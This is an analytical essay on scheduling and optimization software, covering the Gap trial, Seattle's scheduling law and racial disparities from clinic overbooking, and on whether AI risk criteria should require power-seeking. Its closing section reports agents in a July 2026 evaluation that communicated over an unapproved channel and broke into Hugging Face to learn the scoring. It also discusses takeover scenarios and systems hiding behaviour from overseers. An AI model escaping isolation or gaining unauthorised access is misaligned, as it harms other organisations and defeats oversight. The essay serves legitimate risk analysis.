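Gap's scheduling software worked as before, and managers who made the changes usually overrode some or all of its schedules. The trial therefore tested new rules that people applied by hand, not new software.

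Gap had already introduced two weeks' notice and abolished on-call shifts in all its American stores the month before. Because the control stores had these improvements too, the trial can't show what they achieved. It measured what the other changes added, which was fairly little:

| Measure | Weeks with the changes | Weeks without them |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that started at least 15 minutes off schedule | 18% | 17% |
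| Shifts that ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 34% | 40% |
| Shifts at a consistent time of day, out of 16 a month | nearly 10 | about 9 |
| Average scheduled hours per week | 16.6 | 17.7 |

Even so, median sales rose by 7%, according to the 2018 report. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the later journal article about the trial, gives a smaller increase of 3.3% and a 1.8% fall in labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. The article's figures compare all the stores by group, whether or not their managers followed the new practices, so they are probably safer to use. The 2018 report also estimated that the changes brought in $2.9 million over 35 weeks. At the lower rate, the gain would be roughly half that.

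Gap spent only about $31,200 on the extra staffing, though that excludes managers' time. The trial can't separate the effects of its five changes, but the stores used less labour overall, so higher staffing is unlikely to explain the extra sales by itself. Williams and colleagues think sales rose partly because experienced workers were less likely to leave.

Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* describes the result as a win for both sides and attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness. Equitable Growth and Gap both helped fund the trial. The description is a little too generous, because saving labour means paying workers for fewer hours. When the changes affected schedules most, workers in the treatment stores averaged 90 minutes less a week than those in the control stores. About half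 of Gap's part-timers wanted more hours. Some of the lost time came from people using the app to give away shifts they didn't want, but others may have earned less without choosing to.

Average scheduled hours for the 77 workers who received the soft guarantee rose from 21 to 25 a week. The researchers' initial analysis found no sign that this reduced other part-timers' hours.

The clearest health benefit was better sleep. Williams and colleagues found that workers' ratings of their sleep quality improved by 6–8%, but they found no clear average effect on work–family conflict or food insecurity. They tested seven outcomes, so even if none had changed, there would be a 30% chance that at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests were independent. Only about half of the workers answered the surveys. The sleep result would be weak evidence on its own, but a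 later study in Seattle also found that sleep improved.

### Where the instability came from

The trial also casts doubt on the idea that shops have unstable schedules because customers are unpredictable. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the weekly variation in Gap's payroll hours. In one store, individual part-timers' hours swung widely while the average for all 21 of them stayed fairly steady, so the swings must have come from how the store divided the work rather than how much there was.

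In interviews, store managers blamed headquarters for many of the late changes. One expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another used 70 hours of staff time to prepare for an executive's visit that never happened. The interviews don't show what share of the remaining 70% came from headquarters, and some of it came from workers who called in sick or couldn't work as planned. But better forecasting software wouldn't have helped much when the marketing department moved a promotion at the last minute.

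Omissions in the software were partly to blame. Williams and colleagues argue that such programs don't account for the hidden harms of unstable schedules, including poor service and the loss of experienced staff. Gap's program also didn't account for workers' skills, and it made it hard to reuse a good schedule from the previous week. Because payroll is easier to measure than good service, it serves as a proxy for how well a shop is run.

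### Seattle's scheduling law

Seattle's Secure Scheduling ordinance, introduced in 2017, requires large retail and food-service companies to give hourly workers two weeks' notice of their schedules. The companies must pay workers extra if those schedules change or if the workers get less than ten hours' rest between shifts.

Two weeks' notice is a constraint, and the extra payments are penalties in the objective. Suppose a café can save $80 in wages by cancelling a quiet shift but expects to lose $50 in profit from slower service. Cancelling leaves it $30 better off. If it must also pay the worker $40 for the cancellation, cancelling leaves it $10 worse off, so it keeps the shift. The café can still cancel when business is exceptionally slow, but it must share the savings with the worker.

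Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed workers before the law took effect and in each of the two following years. They recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Seattle group had 754 workers in the first survey and 441 in the last. For comparison, the researchers surveyed several thousand employees of the same companies in 24 other large metropolitan areas.

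The study estimated the law's effect using difference in differences, which subtracts the change in the other cities from the change in Seattle. For example, the share of workers who had late schedule changes without extra pay fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 in the other cities, so the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 13 points.

| Outcome | Seattle before the law | Estimated effect of the law |
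|---|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' notice | 57% | −11 points |
| Late changes without extra pay | 70% | −13 points |
| Good or very good sleep | 30% | +11 points |
| Very or pretty happy | 76% | +7 points |
| At least one hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills | 60% | −10 points |
| Psychological distress | 30% | no significant effect |

The method assumes that, without the law, Seattle's workers would have followed the same trend as workers elsewhere. Harknett and colleagues had no earlier data to check this, though they found that unpredictability stayed level from 2017 to 2019 in places without such laws. Anything else that improved life for Seattle's service workers, but not for those in the other cities, would make the law look better than it was.

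The effects were smaller when the researchers compared Seattle with places just outside the city. They suggest that companies may have changed their practices in nearby branches too, which would hide part of the law's effect. Or conditions may have improved throughout the Seattle area for other reasons. The law would deserve more credit under the first explanation and less under the second, but the surveys can't be used to tell which is right. CLEAR's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a US Labor Department review of the study, notes that the study was nonexperimental and relied on workers' own reports.

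Harknett and colleagues also estimate that eliminating all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80%. This estimate deserves little weight. The law reduced the average number of kinds workers experienced from 2.8 to 2.3, and the estimate extrapolates from that drop to one six times as large. It also assumes that the law helped people only by making schedules more predictable, but payments for late changes could also reduce hardship by giving workers more money.

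Many employers didn't comply. Two years after the law took effect, over 40% of covered workers still reported less than two weeks' notice. In Oregon, which passed a similar law, workers told interviewers that they got more notice but that uncompensated late changes continued. Gap's experience suggests that building a rule into scheduling software can help enforce it. The company altered its software so that managers couldn't create on-call shifts, and the practice stopped immediately. Its two-week notice rule, which depended on managers, took longer to establish and never worked well in three stores with high management turnover.

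The Seattle study didn't measure employers' costs or whether employers cut workers' hours, so it can't show whether workers lost shifts in exchange for predictable schedules, as some may have at Gap. The fall in hardship is mildly reassuring, since a large loss of income would probably have increased it.

### How accurate predictions gave Black patients longer waits

A missed appointment leaves a doctor idle, so medical clinics often book two patients into the same slot. Some use machine learning to predict who is likely to miss an appointment, and an optimizer to choose the slots. The optimizer typically minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

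Suppose a clinic has three half-hour slots and four patients. It correctly predicts that Ann and Beth each have a 90% chance of coming, while Carol and Dana each have a 60% chance. The clinic puts two patients in the last slot. If both come, one of them, chosen at random, waits 30 minutes and the doctor finishes late.

If the clinic books Ann and Beth into the same slot, there is an 81% chance that both come. The chance is 54% with one patient from each pair, and 36% with Carol and Dana. Booking Carol and Dana together also leaves the doctor idle least often, because the reliable patients have the other slots to themselves, and it is the best plan on all three measures.

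But it gives all the waiting to Carol and Dana. When Carol comes, there is a 60% chance that Dana comes too, and if both come, each is equally likely to wait. Carol's average wait is therefore 9 minutes, while Ann and Beth never wait. The program's objective counts only the total waiting time. If Carol and Dana are Black and Ann and Beth are not, the schedule discriminates by race, even though the program has no information about anyone's race and makes no errors.

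In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied appointment scheduling using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling methods would make Black patients wait about 30% longer. They tested alternatives on simulated data and on the clinic's data, calculating the waits rather than measuring them in a trial with patients.

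The most successful alternative minimized the waiting time of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. In the toy case, this means doubling up one patient from each pair. The average wait becomes 6.75 minutes for Black patients who come and 4.5 for the others, so the gap shrinks from 9 minutes to 2.25. Doubling up Ann and Beth would merely reverse the disparity, with the two of them waiting 13.5 minutes and Carol and Dana not waiting at all.

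The toy clinic pays heavily for this fairness, because total expected waiting rises by half. The real clinic would have paid very little. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, an article by some of the same researchers, compares the methods:

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Increase in the clinic's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
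| Protect the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Protect the racial group likely to wait longest | no significant gap | 1% |

The cost is probably so low because a real clinic has many more patients, and their chances of attending vary within each racial group. The optimizer can therefore choose a fairer schedule from many that cost almost the same.

Leaving out income and similar data didn't eliminate the gap because patients' records of missed appointments also correlate with race. The race-blind objective, which protects the patients likely to wait longest, did only moderately well. The later article describes this option fairly positively, but Samorani and colleagues concluded that race-blind methods did not achieve both efficiency and fairness.

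Better predictions won't solve the problem. With a crude model that gave everyone a 75% chance of coming, the clinic in the toy case would have no reason to double-book Carol and Dana. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a newer program that uses demographic data and is meant to help clinics double-book. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who attended, it would rank the absent one as riskier about 90% of the time. This accuracy helps the clinic, but it also identifies more precisely which patients would get the worst slots. If long waits discourage those patients from coming back, their attendance records will get worse, and they will be given even worse slots.

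### When managers overrule the software

In the Gap trial, managers in the treatment stores followed a specific set of practices that researchers had developed with them. Managers in the control stores, who worked without those practices, could also overrule the software, and many did. The trial therefore does not show that managers on their own make better schedules than software does.

Experiments outside shift scheduling suggest that unguided overrides can easily do harm. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando, a large European online retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can change them. They found that these changes could reduce profits, especially when the company could have predicted that a change would do badly. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers often delayed orders that a program recommended and rushed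 to place orders that it didn't.

The Zalando result suggests screening overrides rather than banning them. Suppose managers make 100 overrides, of which 30 gain $200 each and 70 lose $100 each, for a net loss of $1,000. If the company can identify and block half of the losing ones, it gains $2,500 instead.

Managers are most likely to improve a schedule when they have information the model lacks. At Gap, they knew who was good at serving customers and who was quick at the till. But managers' interests can also differ from the company's. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes warehouse managers who repeatedly overrode a new staffing system, particularly when following its recommendations seemed to threaten their own area's performance. They may have been protecting their performance figures or responding to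 a real shortage that the system had not detected.

These studies mostly judge overrides by their effect on the business. A manager who gives a tired worker a later start may lower profits slightly and still make the right decision. Gap's managers could edit schedules, but they had to stay within a fixed budget of hours, which limited how much their edits could help workers. One manager described emails to the whole district that highlighted over-budget stores in red.

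### Crises, warehouses and platforms

Stable schedules may be harder to keep in a crisis, but none of these studies tested this. On-call shifts let a shop keep workers in reserve without paying them to be available, so abolishing these shifts removes the reserve. An app for posting shifts can replace only part of it. Gap's workers picked up 72% of the shifts that colleagues or managers posted at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than a day ahead. After a storm, most vacant shifts would be posted with less than a day's notice. A shop that wants both stable schedules and a reserve would probably have to pay people to be available.

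The encouraging financial results from Gap are a poor guide for warehouses. Unstable schedules hurt Gap's sales, so the company could profit from fixing them. Slower picking would directly reduce a warehouse's output, so its owner has less to gain, though job rotation of the kind Amazon tested may be an exception. Even Gap shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days when the trial ended, despite evidence of higher sales.

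Ride-hailing platforms have more in common with the clinic, since they also decide who waits. A platform could change its objective to protect the drivers who spend longest without a paid trip, and the clinic's results suggest that this might affect passengers very little. But better conditions could attract more drivers until the waits lengthened again, which doesn't happen with a clinic's patients. According to *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, American law regulates the use of racial data in hiring but hasn't done so in healthcare. A platform or employer may therefore not be free to copy the clinic's most effective remedy, which was to protect a racial group explicitly.

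## Does the record call for a broader danger criterion?

Software that schedules and paces work has contributed to stranded passengers, late ambulances and injured warehouse workers, all without trying to gain power. This might suggest that people who worry about AI are concentrating on the wrong systems. The argument runs as follows:

1. Optimizers have contributed to serious harm to many people.
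2. None of those optimizers sought power or resisted correction.
3. A danger criterion that requires agentic planning therefore misses some systems that do real harm.
4. So people should adopt a broader criterion.

These optimizers clearly sought no power, but the harm is harder to attribute to them. IndiGo's rosters and Louisville's bus routes are fairly direct examples of optimized plans with too little slack. But Southwest's bigger problem was the lack of a good recovery tool, and at Amazon and Deliveroo, speed targets and a booking score are more likely causes than any optimizer. The argument would be stronger if it covered all software without agency, because a booking score is even less like an agent than a solver is.

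A criterion that required only agentic planning might cover automatic courier dispatch. Carlsmith's criterion also requires strategic awareness, so it excludes all of these systems, none of which had it.

The argument could support three conclusions. The weakest is that software can do harm without agentic planning. The cases establish this, but this is not a new point. Faulty brakes also do harm without planning, and Carlsmith says that power-seeking is only one of many reasons to worry about AI.

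It could also mean that agentic planning isn't sufficient for power-seeking. The cases support this too, if solvers count as agentic planners. But Carlsmith would agree, because he treats strategic awareness as a separate requirement.

Challenging his view would require showing that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without agentic planning. No scheduling failure came near that scale, so the cases can't show this directly. They can only give some evidence about whether people would stop such harm while it was still small.

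### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks people can contain other kinds of harm more easily. A plane crash or nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but that damage "remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people trying to contain it. He grants that pathogens and computer viruses are more like power-seeking AI, though they too lack the relevant intelligence.

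In reply to the broader argument, he says that a system that doesn't seek power may cause a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits how much. It also won't try to keep that power when people move to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

This describes Southwest's crew software well. It could disrupt Southwest's flights only because Southwest had given it the job of scheduling crews. It could not extend itself to other airlines, and it did nothing to stop schedulers from setting it aside and using pencil and paper.

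A system can gain power without seeking it, because people can give it power. A hidden weakness in a program used by one airline can affect only that airline, but if a hundred airlines buy the program, a single storm could expose the weakness at many of them at once. Other airlines' crew software may have had the same gap as Southwest's.

People may also fail to correct passive harm for reasons of their own, as with climate change, one of Carlsmith's examples. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He uses this history to warn that early signs of power-seeking AI might not lead people to act in time. But greenhouse gases don't seek power, so the same history weakens his claim that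 people will correct passive harm.

He also gives more encouraging examples. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, perhaps less than they should have. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people have avoided cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

His claim is about existential catastrophe, so years of unnecessary back injuries wouldn't refute it. But how people handled smaller harms can show which kinds they tend to leave uncorrected.

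### How long correction took

| Case | Who noticed | How long correction took | Who gained from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| London ambulance dispatch, 1992 | Staff, crews and callers, on the first day | About a day and a half | Nobody |
| Southwest's crew scheduling, 2022 | The pilots' union, years earlier; everyone else, within days | Ten days for flights, another six weeks for a software fix | Nobody, once the collapse began |
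| IndiGo's rosters, 2025 | The regulator, which had told the airline to prepare | Flights recovered within weeks; fines for breaking duty rules ran until February | IndiGo, which could fly more with the same crews |
| Louisville's bus routes, 2023 | District leaders, days before school opened | Buses were still late months afterwards | Nobody clearly |
| Deliveroo's booking ranking | Unions, by December 2019 | About ten and a half months after they sued | Probably Deliveroo |
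| Uber's account closures | The drivers who lost their accounts | Uber still hadn't complied six months after the appeal ruling | Uber |
| Foodinho's courier ratings | Italy's data protection authority, by 2021 | Unfinished more than three years after the first fine | Foodinho |
| Amazon's work rates | Amazon's own analysts, in 2020 | Amazon was still disciplining slow workers in 2024 | Amazon, if a faster pace raised output |

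Failures tended to be corrected quickly when they also hurt the organisation running the system, and much more slowly when that organisation gained from delay or lost little by it. Louisville was an exception, because the district had strong reason to fix its bus service but didn't have enough drivers.

Eight cases are too few to establish that incentives caused the difference. The quick corrections also followed sudden, obvious failures, while warehouse injuries build up slowly and have disputed causes. The corrections differed in scale too, since getting planes flying again is a smaller job than changing how a company manages its workers. Southwest's more thorough improvements continued for years.

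The time to correction matters because

$$\text{total harm} = \text{harm per week} \times \text{weeks until correction}$$

if the weekly harm stays constant. A failure that does 100 units of harm a week for two weeks does 200 in total. One that does 2 units a week for four years does 416, although it may never make the news.

Even so, neither is on course for catastrophe. To become catastrophic, the harm would have to grow, spread to many places at once, or become irreversible on a large scale. If the slow harm doubled every year, the four-year total would be 1,560, and the fifth year alone would add more than that. None of the eight cases shows such growth. Amazon's recorded injury rate was lower in 2023 than in 2019, though it didn't fall every year.

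### Whether detection, ability or incentive failed

Detecting the problem was seldom the main obstacle. Southwest's union and Louisville's leaders both foresaw problems. The exceptions include Uber drivers who couldn't see passengers' fares and patients at overbooked clinics, who can't tell from one long wait that Black patients wait longer on average.

The table probably makes detection look easier than it is, because it can't include harm that nobody noticed. People can also notice harm without knowing what caused it, and a disagreement like the one between Amazon's own teams can delay correction for years even if it is honest.

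Southwest and Louisville could not correct the problem quickly because they had trouble doing the work without the software, even though switching it off was easy. London's ambulance service could go back to paper printouts because its staff had been using them until the day before the collapse.

At Amazon, Uber and Foodinho, the main obstacle seems to have been the companies' incentives. Amazon's managers were apparently worried about productivity, and Uber fought in court to keep its methods private.

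Carlsmith was right that the software wouldn't resist, but a company that benefits from a harmful system can, with lawyers, lobbyists and a good understanding of how to keep its advantages. The drivers who challenged Uber, for example, faced a capable opponent. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith's argument, since he counts companies as human agents, but it makes the software's passivity less reassuring.

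### From bad schedules to catastrophe

Several writers argue that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, without any single system obviously seeking power. Their scenarios begin with problems much like those in these cases, but each then adds a step that hasn't happened with scheduling software.

#### Optimizing what people can measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a gap between what people want and what they can easily measure. Police, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than they can measure how much crime they prevent. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can try enormous numbers of strategies and keep the ones that score well. A police force could then lower its crime figures by discouraging complaints and giving people a false sense of security.

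He thinks that for a while people will notice such problems, choose better proxies and add restrictions. Later, the whole system will become too complex for people to correct by reasoning, so they will need automated trial and error for that too, which will also be optimized for measurable goals. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of optimizers will hinder large-scale reform. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for some time.

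Warehouse work rates resemble the early part of Christiano's scenario, since items per hour are much easier to measure than back strain. But Amazon's analysts could still investigate the problem with ordinary statistics and propose remedies that managers understood. The full scenario requires correction to become too complicated for people, not just unwelcome to a company.

The gradual catastrophe may also involve more agency than it first appears to. To hide a rise in crime from surveys, journalists and voters for years, a system would have to plan far ahead and understand how people investigate. Such a system would probably have strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. If so, the catastrophe wouldn't be an example of harm without agentic planning.

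The second half of Christiano's post is about systems that seek influence. He suggests that training may favour them by accident, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. During a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, some automated systems might fail, and the disruption might cause others to fail too. This resembles delays spreading through an airline's network. But he says the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. This half therefore supports keeping power-seeking in the criterion.

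In the comments on the post, Christiano says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post describes what failure would look like if they didn't.

#### An economy that no longer needs people

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. Its categories include technology that turns out worse than its creators expected, and "willful indifference", in which creators allow harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal, such as profit. Louisville's buses look like a small example of technology that turned out worse than expected. Amazon's work rates might be a case of indifference if managers knew the pace was injuring people, but that is still in dispute.

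Critch and Russell also describe harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between many companies' trading programs wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible.

The "production web" story shows how such harm might become permanent. Companies adopt software that automates management and later almost every other job. Those that keep human workers can't compete on price or speed. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to supply one another, until together they can run without outside help. By the time people realise that these firms are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on the firms for basic needs. Shutting the firms down would bring decades of hardship,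 and people can't agree on when or how to do it.

Freight optimizers could be part of such a web, but every organisation in the record depended on people. Southwest needed pilots and passengers, and Amazon needed pickers and customers. None had reached the further step of a closed loop of production that can continue without people.

Critch and Russell compare the resulting dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else. Southwest had a mild version of this problem, but it could recover by cancelling most of its flights for a few days. A country couldn't safely do the same with its food supply.

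The companies in this story also look like strategically aware agents, even if no single company plans the catastrophe. They make deals and pursue profit, size and market share, using objectives their software learned by imitating business leaders. This makes them poor examples of harmless-looking software without agency.

#### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She describes how a disturbance could start in one place, spread through a network, grow as it interacts with other failures, and push the whole system past a threshold.

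Southwest's collapse followed much of this path, from snow at two airports to a failure across its network. But the airline was flying a full schedule again ten days later, whereas Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a series of disruptions that each leave society weaker.

Suppose society starts with 100 units of resilience and collapses if it falls to 40. Each disruption removes 5 units. If people restore 4 units before the next disruption, the 56th causes a collapse, but if they restore all 5, society never collapses. The outcome depends on whether repair keeps up with damage, and a long list of disruptions isn't enough to show whether it does.

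After the most visible failures, such as those at Southwest and the London Ambulance Service, repair seems to have outpaced the damage. The evidence is less encouraging for warehouses and delivery apps, where the same problems continued for years. But it doesn't show that those problems made society as a whole more likely to collapse.

Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and leaves setting the threshold to other work. Without even a rough threshold, it is hard to say what evidence would count against her hypothesis. Bad schedules would be at most a minor contributor to her 2040 scenario, which includes AI-assisted bioterrorism, attacks on power grids, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

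#### Losing influence as workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Workers can strike, consumers can boycott companies, and governments depend on taxes from people's work. If AI replaced most human labour, these sources of influence would weaken together.

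People might notice this and still not stop it. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich but lose their relative influence, and a worse one in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

The paper mentions logistics algorithms as one of a few cases where people have already delegated economic choices to software, but it stresses that humans still guide most economic activity. The software in the record mainly managed human workers, so the paper's argument still depends on AI replacing those workers.

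The cases offer slight support for the idea that organisations look after people partly because they need them. Airlines acted quickly when they couldn't get crews to planes or passengers to their destinations, while companies acted more slowly when the people harmed were warehouse workers or couriers they could replace fairly easily. But the airlines could also have acted faster because their failures were more visible.

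#### Opposition and its limits

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that worsens the danger. He argues that they describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, even though people have often responded to new technology by organising, fighting over it and changing its course.

The record contains plenty of opposition, including lawsuits by unions and drivers and new laws on scheduling and warehouse quotas, so Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail, and the slow corrections in these cases suggest that their concern is reasonable. The danger depends on whether resistance works faster than the harm grows. Jedlička doesn't assume that resistance would be peaceful, and he argues that the expectation of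 advanced AI could provoke severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

These scenarios are a problem for any criterion that sorts AI systems one at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the response would have to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. If that is right, regulators could find every program acceptable and still miss the danger.

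### Deployment and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat accidents, misuse and misalignment as problems that come with a normal technology, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

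Much of the scheduling record fits an emphasis on how people use a technology. London's dispatch program worked tolerably when staff could correct it, and Southwest's crisis would probably have been shorter if the airline had decided to cut flights earlier.

But this evidence comes from programs that couldn't respond when people changed the rules. Extra staff and a paper backup protect well against a solver with bad data, but less well against a system that can look for ways around them.

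The argument for resilience also depends on having enough time. Narayanan predicts, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. This is the less secure part of his and Kapoor's view, because AI has advanced very quickly since they published their essay. If change comes much faster than he predicts, institutions that need more than three years to correct a courier app may not keep up.

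### Four candidate criteria

A good criterion should direct attention to dangerous systems without including nearly everything. One way to compare criteria is to try them on three tools. The first and simplest is a spreadsheet of work-rate targets like the one managers use at many Amazon warehouses. The second is SkySolver, Southwest's crew-recovery program. The third is a modern AI agent that a retailer has told to keep deliveries on time and given access to its email, payments and computers.

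#### Agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They say that a system tends to be more agentic if it has more of these characteristics:

- Underspecification: it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: it affects the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers built it to achieve a measurable objective.
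- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

The spreadsheet scores low on all four characteristics. SkySolver is clearly goal-directed and finds its own assignments, but only within a narrow form of plan, and its suggestions take effect only if schedulers act on them. The delivery agent scores high on all four if the retailer lets it act without approval.

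This scale is more informative than a yes-or-no test, and it can register changes. Chan and colleagues note that Amazon has applied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, to its supply chain. They add that companies have a strong incentive to give systems more agency, because systems that need less supervision cost less to run.

A system can be highly automated without scoring high on agency. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots that work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Low agency does not guarantee low harm, however. Chan and colleagues warn that many small decisions can add up to serious and lasting damage, and they cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise housing costs across the United States.

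#### Severity of use

Regulators can instead ask what people use a system for, as the EU's AI Act does with its list of high-risk uses. The list includes managing workers with AI systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, monitor their performance, or help decide whom to promote or dismiss. The Act requires human oversight of such systems, and employers must tell workers about them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

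The Act's worker category could cover Amazon's comparisons of workers' speed and Deliveroo's booking ranking, provided the software counts as AI. It probably wouldn't cover SkySolver, which assigned crews according to their schedules rather than their behaviour or personal traits. The Act also lists the dispatch of emergency services, which would include a modern version of London's ambulance system, but it doesn't list school-bus routing.

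The Act does not apply at all to an ordinary spreadsheet that only follows rules people wrote. This exclusion makes more sense if AI law is meant to deal with AI and leave dangerous targets to workplace-safety law. It is strange if the criterion is meant to track harm, since a target of 400 items an hour strains a picker's back just as much whether it comes from a spreadsheet or a neural network.

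Chan and colleagues criticised the draft Act for regulating uses but not the development of agentic systems, which could be risky in many uses. The final Act partly addresses this by placing separate duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. A list of uses is hard to apply to the delivery agent because the same agent might write invoices and decide which couriers to suspend.

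#### Dependence without fallback

A criterion based on dependence would rate a system by what would happen if it stopped working. If a crisis brings 100 schedule changes an hour and staff can process only 20 by hand, manual work covers a fifth of the load. An airline could measure this share in an exercise before a storm, and Southwest would probably have done badly.

This criterion would have picked out several of the worst failures in the record. It is also relevant to Critch and Russell's production web, which becomes impossible to stop because people can't live without it. But it also covers electricity, water pumps and payroll systems, so it is a good test for deciding where to keep a backup but a poor one for identifying unusual AI systems.

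The criterion would apply to the delivery agent only later. If the agent were switched off on its first day, the retailer's staff could take over. After two years, the staff who knew how to plan deliveries might have left, and switching it off would be much more dangerous.

#### Reversibility

Reversibility is closest to what makes a catastrophe existential, but it can refer to the decision or to its effects. Changing a target in a spreadsheet takes a manager seconds, but it won't heal an injured back. Southwest could put passengers on later flights, though anyone who missed a wedding could not attend it afterward. The delivery agent might sign contracts, delete records or send private data to outsiders. If it sought power, it might also try to stop people from reversing what it had done.

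| Criterion | Target spreadsheet | SkySolver | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Low | Moderate | High |
| Severity of use | High if the targets injure people | High during a crisis | Changes with the task |
| Dependence without fallback | Low, because managers can set targets by hand | High for a full schedule | Grows as experienced staff leave |
| Reversibility | Easy to change the target, hard to undo injuries | Flights recover, but some losses are permanent | Poor if it can act widely before anyone checks |

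Agency alone is a bad guide to ordinary harm, because by that measure the spreadsheet is the safest of the three tools even if its targets injure thousands of people. Severity of use and the lack of a fallback are more useful criteria for everyday regulation, and a regulator can apply them without settling whether a solver is an agent.

For existential risk, the record gives no good reason to drop agentic planning and strategic awareness from the criterion. A more modest change would be to ask what could keep people from correcting a system in time. They might be unable to see the harm, do without the system, or overcome a company that profits from it. Power-seeking by the system would be another obstacle, and probably the worst, because a capable system could find new ways to block attempts to stop it.

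### The Hugging Face break-in

A recent incident shows how different a modern agent can be from a scheduling program. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

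Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence found no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals. The break-in is at least a partial example, because the agents gained unauthorized access to serve an objective. The reported motive doesn't suggest that they wanted lasting control over people.

The incident resembles what Carlsmith calls a warning shot, an early and containable case of misaligned power-seeking. His examples include systems that break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources. He expects such warnings to help but doubts they will be enough. Developers might train a system to avoid the behaviour they caught without changing the objective behind it. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings because they can better predict what people will detect, whereas a faster processor doesn't make a crew solver with bad data better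 at hiding its mistakes.

This case also resembles the warehouse and delivery-app cases, in which optimizing a proxy caused harm, because the agents were apparently trying to score well. A crew-pairing program with a badly chosen objective produces a bad list of pairings, which a scheduler can throw away. But the OpenAI agents could act on computers directly, and their pursuit of a score led them into another company's systems.
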